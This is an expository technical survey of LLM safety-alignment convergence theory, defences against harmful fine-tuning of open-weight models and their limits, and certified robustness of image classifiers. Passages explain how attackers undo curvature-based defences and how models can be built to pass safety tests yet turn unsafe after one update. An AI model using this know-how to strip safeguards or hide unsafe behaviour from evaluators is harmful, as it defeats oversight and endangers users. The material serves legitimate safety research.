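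Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give their cleanest guarantee for free distributions. Primal-dual methods combine the two goals into

helpfulness + λ · safety − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

with scores shifted so that the constraint reads "average safety ≥ 0". The policy maximizes this expression, and the multiplier λ rises whenever the constraint is violated. Such updates can circle around the solution. When one player minimizes xy over x and the other maximizes it over y, with steps of size 0.1, their distance from the solution grows 145-fold in 1,000 steps. The average of the iterates can still converge, but developers deploy the last model.

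An optimistic method corrects each step with a prediction of the next gradient, for example by replacing the current gradient g with 2g minus the previous one. With this correction, the distance in the same example falls to about 0.6% of its initial value. For free distributions, Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last policy and multiplier converge linearly to the solution. They assume that scores are bounded, that some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, and that the starting model gives every response at least some fixed positive probability.

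The result holds exactly for a policy with a separate adjustable score for every prompt and response. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, that would take more than 10⁴⁵⁰ scores per prompt. For policies with shared weights, a corollary guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the error in each update and on the smallest response probability. The error is measured against an exact natural-gradient step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, or by its pseudo-inverse if the matrix is not invertible.

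An exact step can still fail to make progress. Suppose the network with refusal probability σ(ab) starts at (0, 0), with both weights kept between −2 and 2 and 30% unsafe answers again allowed. The gradient and the Fisher matrix are both zero, so the weights never move, while λ grows without limit because the constraint remains violated. The run therefore does not stay in any fixed neighbourhood of the solution, even though the listed assumptions hold and the update error is zero. Most other starting weights would avoid this problem, so the example is stronger evidence against the corollary than against the algorithm.

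The experiments used yet another algorithm. Li, Ju and Shroff fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model with updates in the style of PPO (proximal policy optimization), which clips large policy changes, and applied the optimistic correction only to λ. They chose large step sizes to destabilize the standard method. Optimistic training then received higher helpfulness and safety scores from automatic scoring models. This supports using the correction to stabilize training, but it does not test the convergence theorem for neural networks.

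### What an average constraint permits

Even an exact solution controls only the average safety score. In an example from Li, Ju and Shroff, a safe answer scores 0.3 and an unsafe one −0.7, so the constraint allows up to 30% of answers to be unsafe. Across 1,000 prompts, the model could meet the constraint by answering unsafely 30% of the time on every prompt, or by answering unsafely every time on 300 prompts and never on the other 700.

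The optimal policy concentrates unsafe answers on the prompts where complying looks most helpful. The closed-form solution multiplies the starting odds of an unsafe answer by exp((d − λ)/β), where d is the extra helpfulness score that the unsafe answer earns on that prompt. With β = 0.1, λ = 1 and even starting odds, the probability of an unsafe answer is 12% where d = 0.8 and 88% where d = 1.2. If a fifth of the prompts have d = 1.2 and the rest have d = 0.8, the average probability is 27%, and this policy is the exact optimum for a limit of 27%.

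A stricter limit on the average probability of an unsafe answer reduces the share of prompts that can reliably produce one, but does not eliminate it. If the average is at most 0.1%, then at most 0.2% of prompts can have a probability of 50% or more, and one prompt in a thousand may still produce an unsafe answer every time. These shares refer to the distribution of prompts used in training, whereas an attacker can search for such a prompt and use it repeatedly.

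## Slow convergence as protection against harmful fine-tuning

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model on harmful examples instead of searching for a prompt that gets past its safeguards. This often removes the safeguards within a few dozen steps. Several research groups have tried to slow this fine-tuning down. They use the same convergence theory that other developers cite to show that training will succeed, but they use it to argue that an attacker's training will take too long.

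### Condition numbers

The condition number κ of a loss is the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian divided by the smallest. A loss with a large κ resembles a narrow valley. The steep walls force gradient descent to take small steps, which make little progress along the gently sloping floor. The bound for strongly convex losses, already used for bilevel problems, guarantees that each step of size 1/L shrinks the squared distance to the minimum by at least a fraction 1/κ, which is 10% if κ is 10 and a millionth if κ is a million.

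*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines an immunized model using the condition number κ. Immunization should make κ much higher on a harmful task without raising it on the ordinary task, and the model should still perform the ordinary task as well as before. The theory covers a model that multiplies its inputs by a matrix θ, and an attacker who keeps θ fixed and trains only a linear layer on top, with squared error. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX and the rows of X are the attacker's inputs.

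Suppose there are two input features and K is the identity matrix for the harmful task. Choosing θ = diag(1, 0.001) gives the Hessian eigenvalues of 1 and 10⁻⁶, so κ rises from 1 to a million. If the second feature is 1,000 times larger than the first in the ordinary task, the same θ lowers κ from a million to 1.

Zheng and colleagues add one term to the training loss that raises κ for the harmful task and another that lowers it for the ordinary task. They prove that each term moves κ in the intended direction when applied on its own with small enough steps, provided the relevant extreme eigenvalue is unique. They acknowledge that these guarantees may not hold when training combines both terms with the ordinary loss, as their algorithm does. None of the theorems gives a minimum number of steps that an attacker would need to learn the harmful task.

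The linear setting has two further weaknesses. First, the Hessian does not depend on the attacker's labels, so two tasks with the same inputs have the same κ for any θ. A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request differ only in the label, so this kind of immunization could not slow training on one without slowing it on the other. Second, the attacker faces a least-squares problem, which can be solved exactly without gradient descent. In an experiment on house prices, the method raised κ 19-fold on the task designated as harmful and slowed gradient descent as intended, but with 79 input features, a laptop can solve the problem directly in a fraction of a second.

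The evidence for deep networks is only experimental. Zheng and colleagues immunized the last blocks of two image classifiers against learning to recognize car models. The condition number for training a new last layer rose 2.4-fold for ResNet18 and 7.9-fold for a vision transformer, and the new layers learned more slowly. According to the bound above, a 2.4-fold increase in κ multiplies the sufficient number of steps by about 2.4. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 62.4% for ResNet18 and rose slightly for the transformer. An attacker who has the weights can also train the whole network, which these tests did not cover.

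### Sufficient and necessary numbers of steps

The function

f(x, y) = ½(10⁶x² + y²)

has a condition number of a million and its minimum at (0, 0). Gradient descent with step size 10⁻⁶ removes x in one step but multiplies y by only 0.999999, so it needs about 4.6 million steps to shrink y a hundredfold. Constant step sizes above 2 × 10⁻⁶ diverge, so no constant step size reduces the number below about 2.3 million. For this method, the slow convergence is real.

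An attacker can choose another method. In the coordinates u = 1,000x and y, the function is ½(u² + y²), and one gradient step of size 1 reaches the minimum. Even without rescaling, a step of size 10⁻⁶ sets x to zero, and a second step of size 1 then sets y to zero. Starting from (1, 1), Adam rescales the gradient so that x and y move identically, as if κ were 1. Adam would lose this advantage if the valley ran diagonally.

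The starting point also matters. From (1, 1), the first step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss from about 500,000 to 0.5. An attacker who is satisfied with a loss of 1 therefore finishes in one step, even though κ is a million.

The bound with κ is an upper bound on the number of steps gradient descent needs to come close to the minimum, so a run may get there much sooner. Carmon and colleagues' lower bound shows only that some smooth function is hard to optimize, and that function need not be the harmful loss of a particular model. Protection requires a lower bound on the number of steps needed to reduce that loss from the published weights, and the bound must hold for every method the attacker might use.

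Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, build this requirement into a definition. A number of updates B certifies resistance to a family of attacks only if

B ≤ the smallest number of updates with which any attack in the family succeeds.

They also derive a standard convergence bound from a PL condition and note that it is an upper bound on attack time, so it does not certify resistance. The family of attacks has to be restricted in some way, since an attacker who downloads somebody else's harmful version of the model needs no updates.

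### Raising curvature without changing outputs

SpecDef (spectral deformation), which Rosati and colleagues propose in their paper on convergence-rate control, raises the smoothness constant L by multiplying the largest singular values of some weight matrices by a factor α. These values measure how strongly a matrix can stretch a vector. SpecDef compensates for the scaling elsewhere in the network so that the outputs stay the same.

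In the network with two weights, for example, (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give identical outputs, but the sharpness rises from 4 to about 20,000. For deep networks, Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the sharpness that contains the largest singular value of a weight matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on how well the matrix aligns with neighbouring parts of the network. Unless those factors vanish, the developer can make the sharpness as high as they like by choosing a large enough α.

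The claim that high curvature slows the attacker has less support. For a run from θ₀ towards a stationary point θ*, the paper gives the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε as

(L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)²/ε²,

but this is a sufficient number, which follows from the standard bound for smooth functions. Applied to f(x, y) from the point (1, 0) with ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10¹⁶ steps, whereas gradient descent takes one.

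Rosati and colleagues also argue, more practically, that high curvature forces the attacker to use a small learning rate, and that below some rate the updates are too small to have any effect. They suggest starting with α around 10⁶ because many language models learn nothing at rates below 10⁻⁶. The argument assumes that the lowest useful rate stays the same when the curvature rises, which is not true of the two-weight network. Suppose an attacker wants the output 2 instead of 1 and uses the loss (ab − 2)² with a learning rate of 0.00005. From (1, 1), one step raises the output to only 1.0002. From (100, 0.01), the gradient is about 70 times larger, and one step at the same rate raises the output to 2.

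Adam is also faster at the sharper point in this example, if its step is small enough. A first step of 0.0001 changes the output by 0.01 there, compared with 0.0002 from (1, 1). Training at the edge of stability shows that even a learning rate above the classical limit of 2/L does not always ruin a run.

### The SpecDef experiments

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Each attack ended when the model scored above 60% on the harmful task or when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. They counted the second outcome, divergence, as a success for the defence. The table shows the average number of steps and final score over three runs. The biosecurity rows use a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which developers had removed biosecurity knowledge.

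| Attack | Optimizer and learning rate | No defence | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | AdamW, 10⁻⁶ | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42%, some diverged | 13 steps, 20%, all diverged |
| Biosecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | AdamW, 10⁻⁵ | 26 steps, 66% | 16 steps, 24%, all diverged | 10 steps, 22%, all diverged |
| Biosecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | AdaHessian, 10⁻⁶ | 126 steps, 62% | 153 steps, 47%, some diverged | 13 steps, 19%, all diverged |
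| Biosecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | Muon, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 316 steps, 61% | 140 steps, 62% | 36 steps, 41%, all diverged |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B | AdamW, 10⁻⁶ | 293 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 67%, some diverged | 13 steps, 62%, some diverged |
| GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA | AdamW, 10⁻⁴ | 580 steps, 61% | 16 steps, 67%, some diverged | 10 steps, 26%, all diverged |

Every attack in the sweeps failed when α was large enough. For harmful requests, this required α = 1,000,000, at which all runs diverged and scores stayed below 5%. Sophia, an optimizer that estimates curvature, already diverged at α = 1,000 at every learning rate tested. No earlier defence in the comparison held across the tested learning rates, so the effect is large against an attacker who uses standard settings.

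But the table mostly shows collapse, whereas the theory predicts slow progress. The lowest learning rate in the main sweep was 10⁻⁶. If α = 10,000 lowers the largest stable learning rate by a factor anywhere near 10,000, all the tested rates were far too high for the modified model. An attacker also loses little when a run collapses after ten steps, because they still have the original weights and can try again.

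At α = 1,000, SpecDef sometimes helped the attacker. With Muon, the attack took less than half as many steps as it did without the defence. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attack ended after an average of 16 steps instead of 580, with a higher score, although at least one of the three runs diverged. Rosati and colleagues expect this acceleration with adaptive optimizers because the gradients grow with the curvature, and they intend the method only for large multipliers.

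As expected for a change that preserves the model's outputs, SpecDef had little effect on benchmark scores. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on MMLU and three other benchmarks changed by at most one point. These scores measure only the model as released, however, and SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for publishing weights. Its developers hope that later versions will restrict training only on particular kinds of data.

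### A limit on the method

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own approach. If inputs are bounded and network components have bounded derivatives, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. An informed attacker can undo this and restore fast convergence, using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model. The result applies to every defence that relies on raising curvature in this way. An upper bound on the resources an attacker needs is sufficient here, because one practical attack refutes a claim of security.

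They tested the attack on a language model with 360 million parameters and all layers modified. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters as the protected model had, and undoing a multiplier of a million took about six times as many. So when the developer made the multiplier ten times larger, the attacker needed about 50% more parameters. In the slowest case, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, so 100 steps would take less than 13 minutes.

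The paper therefore distinguishes between safety and security. In its safety regime, nobody is trying to defeat the protection, and the aim is to keep users from accidentally removing safeguards when they fine-tune a model for something else. In the security regime, attackers are motivated and may have skill and money. The paper recommends convergence-rate control for safety but concludes that it cannot guarantee security, though it may still deter attackers with few resources.

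This is a fair reading of the theorem, but the experiments only partly support even the first use. A customer whose run diverges keeps the safeguards but gets no working fine-tuned model. If the multiplier is too small, an ordinary customer might lose the safeguards sooner than without SpecDef.

### Flat starting points and longer attacks

BECON, a newer method, combines a high condition number κ with a plateau. Nguyen, Le and colleagues also object in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) that an upper bound containing κ does not show that the fine-tuning run is slow. They train the model so that the harmful loss has a small gradient at the published weights, which makes the first harmful updates achieve little. Under the standard non-convex theorem, this starting point would count as nearly converged for the attacker because the gradient is small, even though the harmful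 loss is still high.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss that remains after t steps. The bound is a slowly shrinking share of the initial loss minus a weighted sum of the squared gradients along the way. As printed, the sum leaves out the gradient at the starting point. This makes the inequality fail for f(x, y) from (1, 1), where one step removes almost the entire loss. Including that gradient makes the inequality correct. From (0, 1), with a step size of 10⁻⁶, it then guarantees that some loss remains for about 400,000 steps.

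This is the right kind of bound, but it covers only gradient descent on the full data set and assumes that the Hessian has positive eigenvalues everywhere. It also depends on gradients from later in the attacker's fine-tuning, while the developer controls only the initial gradient.

The experiments suggest that the plateau matters more than the condition number. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. Afterwards, 23.9% of the undefended model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. A higher condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

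Against an attacker who trains only on harmful data, BECON's protection depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. After five passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, BECON kept the share of harmful answers at 1%. The share rose to 34% when the learning rate was raised to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 50% when the attack was extended to 50 passes at the original rate. An attacker can take larger steps where the loss is flat, which is why Rosati and colleagues had already doubted that flattening it would work. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

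Other defences show the same pattern. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four language models and continued a fixed attack for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates. The six did not include SpecDef or BECON. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it had been at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

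One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable than the original from the start. Zloczower and colleagues point out that resistance at one training budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. *TamperBench* (2026), which covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, reports that current defences built in before release mostly fail under systematic testing.

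Step counts also need to be converted into time and money. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), an attack on a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Identical outputs, different updates

SpecDef leaves a model's outputs unchanged but alters its response to training, and a malicious developer could do the same to hide harmful behaviour. The earlier networks with weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give identical outputs, so no test of those outputs can tell them apart. But after one training step of size 0.01 on a harmless example with a target output of 1.1, the first network outputs 1.004 and the second outputs 21.

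In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove a much stronger version. Under mild conditions, for any set of forbidden answers and any data for the next update, a network that gives none of those answers has a counterpart that produces exactly the same outputs but gives a forbidden answer after a single gradient step on that data. So nobody can certify, even with unlimited queries, that a model will stay safe after an update. The number of forbidden answers that can be hidden this way can grow linearly with the network's number of hidden parameters.

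To test whether real language models can behave like this, the researchers trained two to be safe at their current weights but unsafe after one simulated update on 32 harmless instructions from the Alpaca data set. This is the reverse of TAR, which simulates harmful updates so that the model resists them. The table shows the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after one real update with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

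| Model | Before | Same 32 instructions | Other Alpaca instructions | Dolly instructions | GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, manipulated | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B, manipulated | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

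Before the update, the manipulated Mistral looked safer than the original. Updating on other instruction data still triggered the hidden behaviour, but one step on mathematics problems hardly did. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the manipulation failed, and the models were already unsafe before the update.

In the experiments, unlike in the theorem, the manipulated models' outputs differ somewhat from the originals'. Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently broad test might therefore expose the manipulated models, but reply that a malicious developer can add any known benchmark to the training data. They do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, and one of the researchers writes in *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a post about the work, that this is unlikely. The main risk therefore comes from models whose source the user has no reason to trust.

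Testing a model's outputs provides evidence only about the weights tested, so the results may not hold after someone changes them. Users who fine-tune a downloaded model can repeat their safety tests after each update, and may then see behaviour that the update triggered. Developers who publish weights cannot test the versions that others will make. Before release, they can fine-tune copies of the model on harmful and harmless data, with various optimizers, learning rates and budgets, and examine the weights and gradients directly. These tests can reveal a weakness, but they cannot provide the missing lower bound on convergence time for attacks that nobody tried.

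## Certified robustness of image classifiers

A robustness certificate covers even attacks that nobody has tested, provided that the model's weights stay fixed and the attack stays within a stated set. Certificates are most developed for image classifiers, where the set usually contains every change to an image below a given size.

### Intervals through a small network

Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units,

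h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The network computes a score y = h₁ − h₂ and outputs "cat" if y is positive. At the input (2, 1), the hidden units are 3 and 1, so y = 2. In one case an attacker can change each input by up to 0.4, and in another by up to 0.6. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the resulting input ranges and bounds the output of each operation in turn.

| Quantity | Changes up to 0.4 | Changes up to 0.6 |
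|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| x₂ | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| h₁ | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| h₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0 to 2.2 |
| y | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 4.2 |

In the first case y is at least 0.4, which proves that no permitted change alters the answer. In the second case the lower bound is −0.4, so IBP gives no certificate, although the true minimum of y is 0.8. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 2.6, because IBP bounds the two units separately even though both depend on the same x₁.

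Tighter methods keep each unit as an expression in the inputs. In the second case h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ throughout, but h₂ has its kink inside the range. The method DeepZ bounds h₂ from above by the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph:

h₂ ≤ (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2).

Substituting this into y gives y ≥ (1/12)x₁ + (23/12)x₂ − 11/60. The lowest value of this bound is 0.7, at x₁ = 1.4 and x₂ = 0.4, so DeepZ certifies an answer that IBP could not.

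A complete verifier finds the exact minimum by treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases. The network is linear in each, and y is at least 0.8 in the first and above 2.8 in the second. Every further unit with a kink in its range can double the number of cases, so 50 such units can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Practical verifiers use bounds like the ones above to discard most cases early. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

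### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation needs access to every layer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) instead treats the network as a black box. It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel.

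Suppose f returns label A on the noisy pictures with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. The theorem says that g returns A for every change to the picture with Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable stays below 2.33 with a probability of 99%. If A has probability at least p, the other labels share at most 1 − p, so p_B = 1 − p is always a valid bound. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius becomes

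R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with p. An attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy pictures by δ. The base classifier answers A on some region that contains 99% of the original cloud, and the proof needs the region that loses the most probability when the cloud moves. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics, this is the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that region, the probability of A after the move is

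Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of length 1 leaves A with a probability of Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, so A still wins the vote. At length 1.16 the probability falls to 50%. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because a base classifier with this flat boundary would lose the vote just beyond R.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, including its architecture, smoothness and training. If f is badly trained, its predictions are less consistent under noise, which lowers p and shrinks the radius, but the radius remains valid.

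### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues classify n noisy copies of the picture and calculate a lower confidence bound on p, accepting a small chance α that the bound is too high. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies receive label A and α is 0.001, the bound is about 98.9%, and the radius in the example shrinks from 1.163 to about 1.145.

Sampling also limits the certifiable radius. Even if all n copies receive label A, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this cap is 0.75 for 100 samples, 1.60 for 10,000, 1.91 for 100,000 and 2.17 for a million. The same cap applies to a base classifier that gives every picture the same label, although its true radius is infinite.

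Each run has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, which allows up to ten false certificates on average over 10,000 images. The 0.1% limit holds only for one run per image, so it no longer applies if a developer repeats the procedure and keeps the largest radius.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A third approach builds a limit on sensitivity into the network. If the vector of scores never moves by more than L times the change in the input, the gap between the two highest scores shrinks by at most √2 · L times that change. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises equally fast. Dividing the gap by √2 · L gives a certified radius in a single pass through the network. For L = 1 and a gap of 0.6, the radius is 0.42.

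The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always a valid L, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies two numbers by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The product of the constants is 100, but the two layers together return the original numbers, so their combined constant is 1. In the small network above, each of the two linear steps has constant √2, so y changes by at most twice the distance the input moves. At (2, 1), where y = 2, this gives a Euclidean radius of 1, which is exactly the distance to the nearest input with y = 0.

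The bound is exact there because the first step stretches every direction equally. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network almost entirely from orthogonal matrices, which leave all lengths unchanged. Instead of using convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, the network shifts some channels of the image sideways or up and down by one position. This gives up little that orthogonality would have allowed, because the paper proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

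### Certified training

These methods all tend to give small radii or none for an ordinarily trained network, so developers train networks to be easy to certify. In certified training with bound propagation, the developer computes a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on every other label's score, then minimizes the cross-entropy of this worst combination. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training lowers an estimate that may be too low.

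Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that, contrary to expectation, training with tighter bounds produced worse networks. They trained the same network on handwritten digits with five kinds of bound, then measured the share of images for which the network provably gives the correct label under any change of up to 0.3 per pixel. They scored each bound's tightness by how many images it certified, over a range of change sizes, on one fixed network with ordinary training.

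| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

A perfect optimizer would provably remove the paradox whenever one bound is strictly tighter than another, as hBox is tighter than IBP. On the weights found by training with IBP, hBox certifies every picture that IBP certifies, so these weights score at least 86.8% under hBox. Training with hBox reached only 83.7% because gradient descent did not find weights this good.

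Jovanović and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of the training loss. One is discontinuity. Suppose the input to a ReLU unit ranges from b − 1 to b + 1, where b is a trainable weight. At b = 0, CROWN's lower bound on the unit's output is 0. When b is slightly positive, CROWN switches to the line "output ≥ input", so the bound jumps to nearly −1. The gradient on one side does not reflect the jump. IBP's lower bound stays at 0. In the terms of the convergence theorems, a loss with such jumps is not L-smooth for any L.

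The other property is sensitivity, meaning that the loss curves sharply when the weights change slightly. CROWN, CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox all have jumps but DeepZ does not, so sensitivity must explain DeepZ's poor result. This explanation fits the table, but the effects of jumps and sensitivity are hard to test separately because modifying a bound to improve one property often made another worse.

Training failures of this kind reduce the number of certificates without making any of them false. If training with DeepZ leaves 30% of the pictures without a proof, the proofs for the other 70% are as sound as those in the IBP row. Developers can also train with a loose bound and certify the final weights with a tight one.

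### Certified accuracy and size

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the stated radius alters the label. In the LipNeXt rows below, the radius limits the Euclidean length of the change. In the other rows, it limits the change to each pixel. Those results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Their CNN-7 networks were trained with a method based on interval bounds, and a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, then spent up to 1,000 seconds on each picture.

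| Data and network | Permitted change | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | length 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 2/255 per pixel | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 8/255 per pixel | 57.2% | 35.5% |

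The strongest adversarially trained network described earlier, by Bartoldson and colleagues, kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. That is more than twice the certified figure of about 36% in the last row. Most of the gap comes from the networks themselves, because training for provable bounds produces a less accurate classifier. The verifier explains little of it, since α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.3% of the pictures. Even if all of these were robust, the certified network's true robust accuracy would be below 37%. To get a proof, a developer has to give up a network that probably withstands attacks on about twice as many pictures.

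The verifier matters more for a wider version of CNN-7 trained for changes of 2/255. This network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, and the verifier left another 14.3% of the images undecided at the time limit, so the true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to 74.6%.

Certificates now exist for large networks, including the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt models for ImageNet in the table. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for it, but some allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image, so this result is not comparable to a certified accuracy on a test set. The competition's two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 were much smaller, with about 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

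Adding parameters to LipNeXt did not always improve certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic training data, quadrupling the parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at length 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this drop to robust overfitting and counter it by training on synthetic images.

### Small changes and realistic ones

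All the certificates in the table cover a norm ball, which is the set of images within a fixed distance of the original. These distances are small. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers, and a distance of 1, spread evenly over them, changes each by about two thirds of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

Realistic changes are often much longer. If moving the camera slightly alters just 1% of these numbers by half the brightness range, the change has a length of about 19. A certificate with radius 1 doesn't cover it, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

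Some fixes extend the method to other norms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work that uses Laplace noise for guarantees against a limited total change over all pixels, and work that uses inequalities between norms to convert Euclidean guarantees into per-pixel ones. For an image with d values, a Euclidean guarantee of radius R covers any change of up to R/√d to each value. For the smoothing radius of 1.16, that is about 5.3 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 but less than one on ImageNet.

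Other repairs replace the norm ball with a more meaningful set. One benchmark in the competition concerned a camera that moves or turns in a room, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted 6. However, the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark used a generative model to produce sheared versions of handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and refuting 8. These proofs cover whatever the generative model can produce, so a developer also needs evidence that its output resembles real distortions.

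A specification can come closest to actual safety when the inputs have a clear meaning. ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, uses networks with five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Verifiers can therefore check the advice over whole ranges of situations. In the competition, they proved 139 of the 186 properties and found violations of the other 47. Nobody has a comparable formula for the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian.

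### Stable but wrong

A classifier that labels every image "cat" is the extreme case of a stable but wrong model. Its certified radius is infinite at every image, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

A user sees the label and the radius but not whether the label is correct. The LipNeXt model trained for length 1 mislabels 59% of ImageNet test pictures without any attack, and these wrong labels can also have valid certificates.

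Certified accuracy partly fixes this, because it counts only correct answers. But it is a statistical estimate, not a proof about an individual picture. A certified accuracy of 81.7% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures has a sampling error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the estimate applies only to new pictures from the same source. Brau and colleagues point out that a model could certify correctness only if it had access to the true answer when it runs, and they see no method that comes close.

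### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs of robustness usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 is stored as 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1. If a network contains such a sum, the computer can return zero for a score that is positive in the proof.

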